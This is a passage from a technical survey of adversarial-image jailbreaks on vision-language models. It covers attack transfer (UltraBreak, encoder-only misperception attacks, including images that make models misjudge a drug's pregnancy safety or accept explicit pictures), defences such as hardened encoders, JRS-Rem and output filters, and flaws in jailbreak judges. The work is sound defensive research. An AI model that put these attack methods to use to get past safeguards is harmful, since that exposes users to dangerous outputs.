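
The theory has a gap, though. An image is also an input, so Gupta and colleagues' proof implies that the same images would jailbreak two VLMs that responded identically to every image. Their explanation therefore requires VLMs to respond differently to strange images, even when they respond alike to ordinary photographs. The projector can't be the only cause of this difference, because Rando and colleagues' image jailbreaks also failed to transfer between Chameleon models, which have no projector of this kind.

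### Transfer from a single surrogate

In 2026, Cui and colleagues reported much better results with UltraBreak, a method that uses only one surrogate. To keep the image from overfitting to that model's quirks, UltraBreak uses the loss described earlier, which rewards replies close in meaning to the target. It also favours patterns that still work when the image is moved, rotated or resized, and discourages fine noise.

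The resulting images contain letter-like shapes, much as Bailey and colleagues' movable patches did. Cui and colleagues suggest that these shapes transfer because VLMs generally learn to read text in pictures, so different models may respond to them similarly.

They optimised one image on Qwen2-VL-7B and tested it on five other open models.

| Target | SafeBench, no attack | SafeBench, UltraBreak | AdvBench, no attack | AdvBench, UltraBreak |
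|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.9% | 72.7% | 1.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.3% | 60.3% | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 80.3% | 88.3% | 21.4% | 92.9% |
| Kimi-VL | 39.4% | 67.9% | 4.4% | 30.4% |
| GLM-4.1V | 46.0% | 66.0% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| Average | 40.6% | 71.1% | 6.0% | 52.2% |

The AdvBench result is more impressive than the SafeBench one, despite its lower final success rate, because these models rarely comply with AdvBench requests without an attack. The increase also varied widely between models. On SafeBench, success rose by 46 to 50 points on the two other Qwen models and by 8 to 29 points on the rest. On AdvBench, success on LLaVA-1.6 rose by more than 70 points, but the image may have contributed little, because UltraBreak also rewords the request and the new wording worked about as well on that model without the image.

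Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V provide the best evidence of transfer between unrelated models, with attack success rates on AdvBench rising from under 5% to about 30% for both. That is far from reliable, but well above the near-total failure that Schaeffer and colleagues reported.

Removing the method's restrictions on the image made the attack overfit to the surrogate. Success on SafeBench rose from 81.6% to 89.8% on the surrogate but fell from 71.8% to 52.0% on average across four unseen models. With the restrictions but the usual exact-word loss, the average on unseen models was 55.8%, so both the restrictions and the method's own loss help the attack transfer. An attacker who judged images only by their success on the surrogate would have chosen the unrestricted version, which transfers less well.

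### Can both findings be right?

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Schaeffer and colleagues searched for images that made specific answers likely, without requiring the images to keep working when transformed. Cui and colleagues' experiments suggest that such images should transfer poorly to other models. UltraBreak's restrictions are also close to what Schaeffer and colleagues thought might be necessary for transfer. The earlier failure is therefore good evidence that the standard search doesn't produce transferable images, but weaker evidence that VLMs in general resist transfer.

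The choice of models also affects transfer. Qi and colleagues' strongest transfer was between models with the same language model. Two of Cui and colleagues' five targets belong to the surrogate's family, though they note that these models had separate training pipelines. When Lan and colleagues varied the surrogate for two targets, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen-VL, surrogates from the target's own family consistently gave higher success rates. But being related is not enough by itself, because many of the pairs that Schaeffer and colleagues tested shared an encoder or a language model.

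Some of the remaining gap comes from what each study counted. Qi and colleagues counted toxic text, which MiniGPT-4 produced about a third of the time even without an attack. Cui and colleagues reported 71% on SafeBench, but the baseline was 41%, so the attack added 30 percentage points.

However, lenient scoring probably doesn't explain UltraBreak's success. On Cui and colleagues' 0-to-1 scale, which rates how specific and convincing replies are, Qwen-VL-Chat's average on AdvBench rose from 0.02 to 0.55, and GLM-4.1V's from 0.02 to 0.19. Only 30% of the attacks on GLM-4.1V succeeded, so the successful replies must have been fairly detailed to produce that average. Running UltraBreak on the models that resisted Schaeffer and colleagues' images would be a more direct comparison.

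### Attacks that use only the vision encoder

Another group of attacks ignores the language model altogether. The attacker picks a target picture and changes a different one until the encoder produces similar vectors for both:

x* = argmin over x in B of D( E(x), E(x_target) )

Here E is the vision encoder and D measures the distance between two sets of vectors. The objective is designed to change the visual features the model receives. It includes no text and no term for whether the model refuses.

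Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, used this approach to make a VLM describe a military tank as an ambulance. The encoder holds 1.6 to 18% of the weights in the four open models they attacked, so searching through it takes little compute. On Qwen2.5-VL the search took about 100 seconds, while a search through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

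Zini and colleagues paired 1,000 pictures with random targets. At a perturbation budget of about 13/255, the model described the chosen target in 2 to 41% of cases, depending on the model. Making the description wrong in any way was much easier and worked at least 93% of the time on all four models. These attacks caused misperceptions rather than jailbreaks. Each model was also attacked through its own encoder, so the results don't show whether the attacks transfer between models.

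Attacks that make a model misperceive an image transfer well, even to large commercial models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used ordinary PGD on a set of public CLIP encoders to alter photographs of eight well-documented historical events, so that the encoders would associate them with the phrase "fake news". They then asked commercial models whether the events were real. GPT-5.4 called them fake 67.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 37.5% and Grok 4.2 97.5%.

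In another test, they altered a picture of an acne drug that causes birth defects to resemble a pregnancy supplement. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 classed the drug as safe to take during pregnancy in all five attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it correctly. This attack needed a larger budget, 32/255, because the models could detect the name on the box.

More specialised methods also work on commercial models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7 in making the model see a chosen target, so the newer version was no more resistant. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) matches local details of the target picture as well as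 its overall content, and reports that this consistently outperforms earlier transfer attacks on open and closed models.

### Why does misperception transfer so much better?

Zhang and colleagues think misperception transfers because different models share low-level visual representations. That can't fully explain it, since image jailbreaks often failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder. The attack's objective probably matters too. An encoder attack moves the image's vectors towards those of a real picture, which every projector has learned to handle. A search through the whole model can end at vectors that no photograph would produce. Projectors haven't learned to handle these, so there is little reason to expect two of them to respond alike. UltraBreak's letter-like shapes fit this account, because the target has also learned to recognize letters.

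Misperception can still defeat a safeguard when the picture itself contains the forbidden material. Zhang and colleagues asked three image-generating systems to redraw ten sexually explicit pictures as cartoons, and all three refused every request. When they altered the pictures so that their encodings resembled those of toys, the systems accepted 70 to 100% of the requests, and the cartoons kept the explicit content. Zhang and colleagues don't call this a jailbreak, because the model behaves properly given what it perceives. But the safeguards should still have stopped the output, and training a model to refuse more often won't help if it doesn't recognize the content it should refuse.

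The same trick is much less useful for the jailbreaks in earlier sections. If the harmful request is in the text, changing the visual input does not hide it.

*Multi-Faceted Attack* (2025) reports that an image optimised through the encoder and projector of LLaVA-1.6, without the language model, got past safeguards on nine unseen open and commercial models 44.3% of the time. This suggests that an encoder attack can cause jailbreaks if its target is chosen for that purpose. How much the image contributes depends on how often those models comply without an attack. In Cui and colleagues' tests, compliance without an attack ranged from 0% for Qwen2.5-VL on AdvBench to 80% for LLaVA-1.6 on SafeBench.

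### What about current closed models?

Cui and colleagues also tried UltraBreak on three commercial models. The average success rate was 32.3%, compared with 20.0% without an attack.

| Target | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% | 16.0% |

The percentages imply about 50 requests per model, so each increase is only five to seven requests and could be chance. The combined increase, from 30 to 48 successes in about 150 attempts, is more convincing. Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests, partly to avoid being blocked by the companies, so the results may not apply to those requests. All three targets were small, cheap models when they came out, and they are now old.

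Li, Ren and Zhu tested larger models, which are also old now. They tried attention-diverting images optimised on Qwen-VL with four sets of harmful requests. The images succeeded on average 17.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Images made with Qi and colleagues' method reached only 10.0%, 5.9% and 11.6%, so the models probably didn't comply often without an attack. Success varied widely between the sets of requests, from 11.4% to 58.7% on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

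Lan and colleagues attacked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the most recent closed models in these jailbreak studies, with images optimised on three old open models. The attack succeeded 67.0% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70.7% on Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 40.4% and 42.9% without the adversarial image. An image optimised on old open models can therefore help against a newer closed model. But the attack also shuffles the words of the request, makes a new image for each request and keeps trying until the target gives a sufficiently harmful reply, up to about 100 times, so the results don't show that one image, made once and sent once, would be effective.

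None of these studies tested a transferred jailbreak image on a leading model from 2026. The misperception results on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 show that adversarial images made using public encoders can affect such models, but those tests didn't measure refusals, and a model can misidentify a photograph and still refuse a harmful request about it.

It's also hard to predict whether transfer will get easier. In Cui and colleagues' tests with Qwen models, transfer improved with a larger surrogate but weakened as the target grew from 3 to 32 billion parameters. Attackers will have better open models to use as surrogates, but the leading closed models are probably far larger than any target in those tests. Some researchers think that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow. Gupta and colleagues suggest that if this is true of image representations too, the mismatch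 that seems to have protected VLMs from jailbreaks built on other VLMs may shrink.

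## Which defences hold when the attacker knows about them?

Several proposed defences rely on a test in which researchers optimise images on an unprotected model, add the defence and count how many images still work. Even a change that isn't meant as a defence can pass this test, because many attack images fit one model so closely that almost any change breaks them. In Schaeffer and colleagues' transfer tests, for example, one jailbreak image had no effect on a near-copy of its target that had gone through an extra training stage.

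An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. If the defence turns the image x into D(x) before the model receives it, the attacker should solve

x* = argmin over x in B of Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | D(x), qᵢ)

An image optimised without the defence in place was not optimised to bypass it, so its failure is weak evidence that the defence works. Several defences for image classifiers looked strong until researchers designed attacks specifically for them, as the 2018 work on obfuscated gradients showed.

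Most of the defences below matter only when the attacker targets a copy of the model that someone else runs, because anyone running their own copy can switch off safeguards that aren't part of the weights.

### Cleaning the image

Qi and colleagues tried to clean their universal images with DiffPure, a method that first adds random noise:

x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · η

Here x is the attack image, η is the noise, and √(1 − α) sets the noise's strength. The noise should mask the adversarial pattern. A diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, then reconstructs a clean image. The table shows the share of MiniGPT-4's continuations that an automated classifier labelled toxic. With an ordinary photograph, that share was 34.8%.

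| Attack image | Not cleaned | Light noise | Medium noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| ε = 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| ε = 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| No limit | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

Cleaning brought toxicity for the two strongest images close to the level for an ordinary photograph. It worked least well on the image with the tightest budget, where light noise removed only about a fifth of the attack's effect. This is a problem because a third party hiding an attack in a normal-looking picture would use a faint perturbation. The pattern may be partly chance, since there was only one image per budget.

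Even on that image, cleaning removed much of the attack's most distinctive effect, an increase in identity attacks. These appeared in 8.4% of continuations before cleaning and in 2.7% to 4.0% after, compared with 2.7% for the ordinary photograph.

All these images were optimised without the cleaning step, and Qi and colleagues warn that the defence might fail against adaptive attacks. The defence also requires running an image generator on every picture a user submits, and the redrawing could blur small print or other details that honest users need.

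A defence that needs less computation is to add noise to the image without removing it afterwards. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested this in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, using LLaVA with its usual CLIP encoder. Their attacks aimed to make captions and answers wrong, not to jailbreak the model. The noise raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of models with hardened encoders, and barely changed performance on ordinary images. The improvement persisted when the attacker knew that the defender would add noise but not exactly which noise.

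Malik, Naseer and Khan attribute the protection from noise to how the encoder reacts. Noise moves the vectors of an adversarial image much further than those of an ordinary one, and it moves them back towards the original picture. The cosine similarity between the attacked and original vectors rose from 0.53 to 0.71, still well short of the about 0.95 that a hardened encoder achieves without noise. They acknowledge that the protection doesn't extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers.

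Changing the prompt helps even less. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that a warning about possible tampering, or even a random sentence before the question, made LLaVA more robust. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a stronger attack, scoring LLaVA's captions by how closely they matched human ones. The score fell from 126 on ordinary images to 3.0 under attack at 4/255, and the best prompt raised it only to 5.3. The original result seems to have depended on the attack being weak.

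### Training the encoder against attacks

Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the training process. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a contest between two searches:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner search looks for the change δ, within the budget ε, that most increases the loss L on a training image x with correct answer y. The outer search then adjusts the weights θ to reduce that loss, averaged (E) over the training data. The model is therefore always trained on attacks against its current weights. Running an attack at every training step takes a lot of extra compute, often five to ten times the usual amount according to Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) in *Double Visual Defense*.

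The best-known shortcut is FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues published in 2024. It briefly fine-tunes an existing CLIP encoder with adversarial training while keeping its vectors close to those of the original encoder. A developer can then swap the new encoder into a finished VLM without retraining the rest. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues argue that keeping the vectors close to the originals limits how robust the encoder can become. TeCoA, an older method, also fine-tunes CLIP.

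Later projects used far more compute for training. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained a CLIP-style encoder against attacks from the start, using billions of captioned images. This took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. They then trained a version of LLaVA on adversarial images too. They tested each model by trying to force it to produce one of six chosen sentences, using ten pictures per sentence. The last two columns give accuracy on ordinary images.

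| Training of the encoder or VLM | Forced sentence, 4/255 | Forced sentence, 16/255 | General questions | Questions about text in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100% | 100% | 76.6% | 46.1% |
| TeCoA | 0% | 26.7% | 62.9% | 20.4% |
| FARE | 0% | 65.0% | 67.8% | 27.1% |
| Double Visual Defense, trained at 4/255 | 0% | 20.0% | 74.1% | 44.5% |
| Double Visual Defense, trained at 8/255 | 0% | 3.3% | 69.4% | 38.9% |

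Attacks on the hardened models are meaningful tests against an informed attacker because the defence is in the weights, so an attack that uses the defended model's gradients already takes it into account. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, no attack on a hardened model succeeded. At 16/255, attacks on the best model succeeded twice in 60 attempts, while FARE's encoder failed most of the time.

Hardened encoders make models less accurate on ordinary images. FARE's encoder lowers accuracy by 9 percentage points on general questions and 19 on questions that require reading. The most robust of the newer models loses about 7 points on each, but its encoder is larger than CLIP's, which probably hides some of the loss. Hardened encoders also handle bad weather and poor contrast worse. When Malik, Naseer and Khan compared captions under the mildest and thickest simulated fog, the score fell by 14%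 with standard CLIP, 84% with FARE and 61% with an encoder adversarially trained on web-scale data.

A model that resists a forced sentence may still describe the image poorly. For two of the six sentences, the most robust model never produced the attacker's text at 16/255, but its caption scores were less than half those at 4/255. Wang, Xie and colleagues point out that a model that ignored the image altogether would have an attack success rate of zero.

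Adversarial training also needs a robust encoder to start from. When Malik, Naseer and Khan trained an ordinary CLIP-based LLaVA on adversarial images, its average caption score on normal images fell from 100 to 55, and its score under strong attack was zero. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried the same thing, and their model didn't work at all.

Adding a second, weaker encoder undoes the benefit of a hardened one, because the attacker needs to mislead only one of them. In Malik, Shamshad and colleagues' tests, a hardened encoder alone scored 93 on captions against perturbations of 4/255, but only 18 when combined with standard CLIP.

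### Why small budgets leave a gap

Adversarial training prepares the model for images within a small distance of the training pictures. At a limit of 4/255, each pixel value can change by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. An image that starts from random noise and has no limit on its changes lies far outside this range. Qi and colleagues objected in 2023 that a jailbreak image doesn't have to look normal, so defences that assume a small perturbation may not apply.

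The earlier toy model of refusal shows what hardening can achieve. There, an attack at 16/255 moved the refusal margin by 9.4, which was enough to turn near-certain refusal into near-certain compliance. Suppose that adversarial training makes every weight a quarter as large. An attack at 4/255 then moves the margin by

4/255 × 0.00025 × 150,528 ≈ 0.6

and the model still refuses 98.8% of the time. But an attack at 64/255 moves it by 9.4, as much as the original attack did. Hardening has made the attacker use four times the budget. That is a real obstacle for a third party who wants to hide the attack in a photograph, but hardly any for a user who can submit static.

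Malik, Naseer and Khan used Qi and colleagues' method to test larger budgets on several versions of LLaVA. They counted toxic replies to about 1,200 prompts.

| Encoder | ε = 16/255 | ε = 64/255 | ε = 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Web-scale adversarial training | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| The same, with LLaVA also trained on attacks | 196 | 252 | 261 |

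FARE halves the number of toxic replies at 16/255, four times its training budget, but gives no protection at 128/255. The encoders with web-scale training do much better and still roughly halve the number at the largest budget. Protection can therefore extend well beyond the training budget, although these tests did not include images with no limit on the perturbation.

The figures need some caution. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues had already published most of the middle column in 2025, but they reported those results for a budget of 128/255 and gave the figure of 272 for a different encoder. The count of toxic replies for standard CLIP also falls as the budget rises from 16/255 to 64/255, although a larger budget can't make the best available attack worse. Either the search didn't find the best attack, or a lower loss stopped producing more toxicity. Without a count for ordinary images,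 it isn't clear how many of the remaining 200 to 300 toxic replies are due to the attack.

Hardening helps less against the black-box version of HADES, which relies on printed words and generated pictures. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues found that it succeeded on 62% of requests with standard CLIP, 56% with FARE and 45% with their best encoder in this test. This makes sense because a robust encoder is meant to pass on what a picture actually shows. Some of the reduction may even come from the best encoder misreading the harmful word, since it answered 25% of questions about text in images correctly, compared with 44% for standard CLIP.

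The two kinds of attack may also converge. When Wang, Xie and colleagues attacked their hardened models with perturbations of up to 16/255, parts of the target sentence became readable in the image. If noise no longer works, the optimisation apparently produces content that the encoder is meant to recognise.

### Correcting the model's internal state

Wei and colleagues built a defence, JRS-Rem, on their finding that images can push a model's internal values from refusal towards compliance. For each request, it compares the internal values with and without the image and measures how much of the difference points in the jailbreak direction. If the cosine exceeds 0.2, it subtracts that part just before the model begins its reply:

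h′ = h − s · d

As before, h is the list of internal values at one layer, d is the jailbreak direction and s is the shift along it. The threshold lies between the values that Wei and colleagues typically found for harmless requests and for successful jailbreaks, so the method leaves most ordinary conversations unchanged. It requires two extra passes through the input, which add little to the computation needed for a long reply.

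They compared it with four other defences on LLaVA-1.5. AdaShield adds a safety instruction to the prompt, and ECSO replaces the image with a written description. ShiftDC and CMRM also edit internal values, but remove different parts of the image's effect. The first two columns show attack success on HADES's pictures with printed words. The others show scores on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, and MME, a test of general visual ability.

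| Defence | Harmful text and picture | Harmful content only in the picture | ScienceQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 67.0% | 64.0 | 1,755 |
| AdaShield | 29.0% | 35.2% | 39.5 | 1,292 |
| ECSO | 31.6% | 44.1% | 57.8 | 1,506 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9% | 60.4% | 64.1 | 1,573 |
| CMRM | 74.5% | 52.6% | 45.2 | 680 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4% | 35.3% | 64.0 | 1,755 |

JRS-Rem gives the best protection when the text is openly harmful, and it barely affects ordinary use. When the harmful content is only in the picture, it does no better than AdaShield on LLaVA-1.5, and more than a third of attacks still succeed. This weakness may be specific to that model, since JRS-Rem cut the success rate of these attacks from about 67% to 9.2% on ShareGPT4V and 3.6% on InternVL-Chat.

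The direction comes from HADES examples, which might have given JRS-Rem an advantage in this comparison. But when Wei and colleagues calculated it from two other collections, attack success rates changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. The defence also helped on newer models, although they had less to gain. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it reduced attack success on the same HADES pictures from 2.4% to 0.9%.

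Unlike most of the inference-time defences here, JRS-Rem has been tested against an attacker with full knowledge of it. Wei and colleagues attacked a protected LLaVA-1.5 with a patch covering a quarter of each HADES image. The attack succeeded 12% of the time when they made the patch without knowledge of the defence, and three versions made with full knowledge succeeded 14%, 6% and 12% of the time. With 100 examples, a measured rate of 12% is compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 20%, so knowing about the defence made no detectable difference.

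This is encouraging, but the attack may have been too weak to test the defence properly. The patch made without knowledge of the defence seems to have added nothing even on the unprotected model, so the same kind of search is unlikely to defeat a protected one. A malicious user could also change the whole picture instead of a quarter of it. A better test would start from an optimised image that clearly works on the unprotected model, such as one of the universal images from Rahmatullaev and colleagues, then repeat that search with the defence in place.

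JRS-Rem is also limited because it measures only what the image adds. An adversarial suffix in the text is present both with and without the image, so any effect it has on its own cancels out. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't address text-only jailbreaks. It may therefore give only partial protection against joint attacks such as UMK, whose suffix contributes to the jailbreak. Wei and colleagues also haven't tested it on models with more than 19 billion parameters.

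### Detecting the attack

A detector tries to recognise and block an attack, without repairing the image or the model. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) describes one called JailGuard, which covers both text and images. JailGuard alters the input in several ways and compares the model's responses. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it treats the input as a likely jailbreak. The survey reports that JailGuard did better than the main existing methods on a collection of multimodal attacks.

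JailGuard, like cleaning, relies on attacks being fragile. An ordinary question about an ordinary photograph should get much the same answer after a small change, while a finely tuned attack may stop working. The detector therefore needn't have seen the particular attack before. But it should work less well on images like UltraBreak's, which Cui and colleagues optimised to survive being moved, rotated or resized. Running the model several times on every input also takes a lot of compute.

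Other detectors use the model's internal values. Wei and colleagues mention HiddenDetect, which uses signals related to refusal, and JailNeurons, which uses a small set of neurons. Neither has to compare several responses, but both need access to those values, so only whoever runs the model can use them.

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images. Out of a million images, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks and flags about 10,000 ordinary images, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. A service could use such a detector to trigger a second check, but refusing every flagged request would annoy many honest users.

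### Checking or replacing the answer

ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On") combines a check on the answer with a change to the input. The VLM first answers normally, then checks whether its answer is safe. If not, it writes a text description of the image and answers again using the description in place of the image, so that it can rely on refusals learned from text.

In Wei and colleagues' comparison, ECSO reduced the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 84.9% to 31.6% when the text was openly harmful. ECSO turns images into text, so at best it makes the model as safe as it is with text alone. It probably couldn't have done much better here, because LLaVA-1.5 also complies with many harmful text-only requests. Li and colleagues measured 26% compliance with such requests, though on their own instructions and with a different judge.

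ECSO lowered scores on ordinary tasks, such as from 64.0 to 57.8 on ScienceQA, but it would probably lower them less in normal use. Wei and colleagues left out its initial safety check to compare the methods on equal terms, so the model lost the image on every question. With the check in place, the model should keep the image for most harmless questions.

These results come from generated pictures and printed words, not optimised images. An adversarial image might be harder to defend against, because the same VLM writes the description and judges the first answer. An image that changes how the model responds to a request could also affect those tasks. For example, Luo and colleagues' images produced the word "unknown" for 34% of caption requests. A separate captioning model would be safer if it used a different encoder.

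An output filter avoids this problem if it is a separate model that reads only the finished reply. The image can then influence the filter only through the words it makes the VLM write. The attacker needs a reply that is harmful enough to be useful but that the filter classifies as safe, which is a stricter condition than getting past refusals alone.

Filters still make mistakes. Wei and colleagues scored replies with two safety classifiers, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4, and a list of refusal phrases. They warn that such a classifier may miss a harmful reply that is incomplete or avoids explicit words, and may flag a safe but complicated one, so they required at least two of the three judges to agree. Attackers can also target a safety classifier directly. The AI agents in the *Claudini* experiments did this, but their attack used the classifier's gradients and altered a request rather than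 a VLM's reply.

### Which defence suits which attack?

An encoder hardened by adversarial training is the best-supported defence against target-specific attacks hidden in ordinary-looking pictures. The attacker is usually a third party who can change the picture only slightly, which is the situation this training is designed for, and researchers have tested it against attacks that use the defended model's gradients. Safeguards that look for harm are much less useful. If an image makes an assistant recommend a certain phone, there is no refusal to restore and no toxic content for a filter to detect.

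Universal jailbreaks are harder to stop because the user is the attacker and doesn't have to limit changes to the image. Hardened encoders make these attacks more difficult but don't prevent them. Removing the jailbreak-related shift looks promising, but its only adaptive test used a weak attack. A separate output filter is a sensible addition because it doesn't depend on how the image causes the jailbreak. Defending against joint attacks such as UMK also requires covering text, so *E²AT*'s joint training suits them better than hardening the encoder alone.

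Hybrid attacks that rely on readable words and recognisable pictures call for better refusals, because cleaning the image would leave this content in place even if it worked as intended. Turning the picture into text helps, and training the model to refuse harmful pictures seems to help more. Li and colleagues' retraining almost stopped HADES, but they report no adaptive attack, so the gradient-based part of that result has the same weakness as the purification tests.

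A service can combine several of these defences, but the benefit depends on how they are connected. An attacker can choose the weaker of two encoders placed side by side, but a jailbreak has to get past all three defences if the service uses a hardened encoder, a model that refuses harmful pictures and a separate filter on the reply. The added safety depends on whether one image and text can defeat all three at once, so researchers need to attack the whole system rather than multiply the failure rates of its parts.

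## What do the reported success rates measure?

An attack success rate depends on how the replies are judged as well as on the attack. Carlini and colleagues searched each reply for a chosen toxic word. Qi and colleagues read some replies by hand and scored others with automated toxicity tools. Li and colleagues scored their HADES attack with a classifier trained to recognise harmful replies.

Wang, Ji and colleagues judged UMK's replies by hand because keyword checks tend to inflate success rates. Cui and colleagues scored UltraBreak with both StrongREJECT, the 0-to-1 quality score mentioned earlier, and HarmBench's judge, a language model trained for the task. HarmBench's judge counts a harmful answer as a success even if it comes with a warning, but doesn't count a reply that only discusses the request.

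### One request, four replies

Suppose a bakery trains its assistant never to reveal the recipe for its treacle cake, and a customer uses an adversarial image to ask for it. This table shows how four possible replies would do on four tests.

| Reply | Contains "treacle" | Is abusive | Attempts the recipe | Gives a usable recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to give the treacle cake recipe, then stops | Yes | No | No | No |
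| Insults people who want treacle cake | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gives a treacle cake recipe with no quantities | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Warns that the recipe is secret, then gives it in full, calling the treacle "dark syrup" | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The success rate is 75% by word search, 25% by toxicity, 50% by attempted compliance and 25% by usefulness. The 25% rates for toxicity and usefulness count different replies. The only reply that harms the bakery counts as a failed attack under both the word search and the toxicity test.

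Even two tests for toxicity can rank attacks differently. Wang, Ji and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers on MiniGPT-4's continuations. The first classified 72.0% of outputs as toxic with an image optimised for agreement and 67.2% with an image optimised on hateful sentences. The second gave 56.3% and 62.0%, reversing the order.

A quality score such as StrongREJECT can show differences that a yes-or-no judge misses. On AdvBench, UltraBreak succeeded on about 72% of requests against both Qwen2-VL and Qwen-VL-Chat, but its average StrongREJECT score was 0.45 on Qwen2-VL and 0.55 on Qwen-VL-Chat.

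### How often are the judges wrong?

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with human labels on 596 replies from HarmBench. A judge's precision is the share of its reported successes that are real, and its recall is the share of real successes that it finds. HarmBench's classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it counted too many successes. Three general language models used as judges had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

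If 50 of 100 replies are real successes, a judge with the classifier's recall and precision would label about 58 as successes (50 × 0.974 recall / 0.835 precision). The language-model judge with the lowest recall would label three or four as successes, and the one with the highest recall would label 35 to 40.

Gao also added harmless framing around harmful replies without changing the harmful text. The framing reversed the language-model judges' verdicts 57 to 100% of the time, and a single refusal sentence at the start reversed them 39 to 88% of the time. This matters for VLMs because Wei and colleagues found that many of the models' harmful answers included a warning.

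Other evidence is more favourable to language-model judges. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 replies and agreed with each other 93% of the time. Three language-model judges agreed with the experts 88 to 97% of the time. But high agreement doesn't rule out low recall. If only one reply in ten is a real success, a judge that never reports success is still right 90% of the time.

Adding more judges may not solve the problem. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of text jailbreaks spread over several messages, used two recent safety models to judge the same attacks. The resulting success rates differed by about 30% for two of the target models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that agreement between judges was a poor predictor of whether they were right.

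A judge's errors would matter less for comparisons if they affected every attack and model equally. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show what happens when they don't. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two models. If the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first model's replies, the reported success rate is 60%. If it has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second model's replies, the reported rate is 46%. The first model looks much less safe, even though the judge is right about 80% of replies in both cases.

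The formula also shows why false positives inflate the reported success rate most when attacks rarely work. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested several judges on 100 replies labelled by three experts, and the judge used with GCG had a false positive rate of 23%. With that judge, an attack that never worked could appear to succeed 23% of the time.

### What happens without an attack?

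On SafeBench, LLaVA-1.6 complied with 80.3% of requests before any attack. UltraBreak's 88.3% success rate on that model is therefore only 8 percentage points above the baseline.

Cui and colleagues attribute the high starting rate to weak safety training in the underlying language model. The starting rate also depends on the choice of requests. With the same judge and no attack, LLaVA-1.6 complied with 21.4% of AdvBench requests and 35.1% of those in MM-SafetyBench, a third collection.

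Some supposedly harmful requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 requests that models complied with 31 to 52% of the time without an attack. The set included questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Cui and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out SafeBench's questions on law, finance and health, which makes the 80% success rate on LLaVA-1.6 harder to dismiss.

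The no-attack rate can change the conclusion about whether an attack image transfers to another model. Cui and colleagues also tried UltraBreak on two larger commercial models from 2025. It succeeded on 26% of requests on GPT-5 and 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the rates without an attack were 24% and 30%, so there is no sign that the attack helped.

*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two models and measured success rates of only 2.2% and 9.0%, even though every request used a jailbreak wording. The requests and judges were different, and GPT-5 judged the replies in *MMJailBench*, including its own. Neither pair of figures measures how safe these models are in general.

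Tests of an image attack also need a baseline with an ordinary image, since a blank image roughly doubled LLaVA-1.5's rate of harmful replies in Li and colleagues' tests. In *MMJailBench*, a blank image had a much smaller average effect across 16 newer models. The success rate was 34.8% with no image, 37.0% with a blank one and 35.5% with random noise. Pictures related to the request raised it to between 43.2% and 47.7%, with forged authorisation documents the most effective. For these models, the content of an image seems to matter more than its presence, although these are averages and individual models may have moved in opposite directions.

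### Is it the image or the wording?

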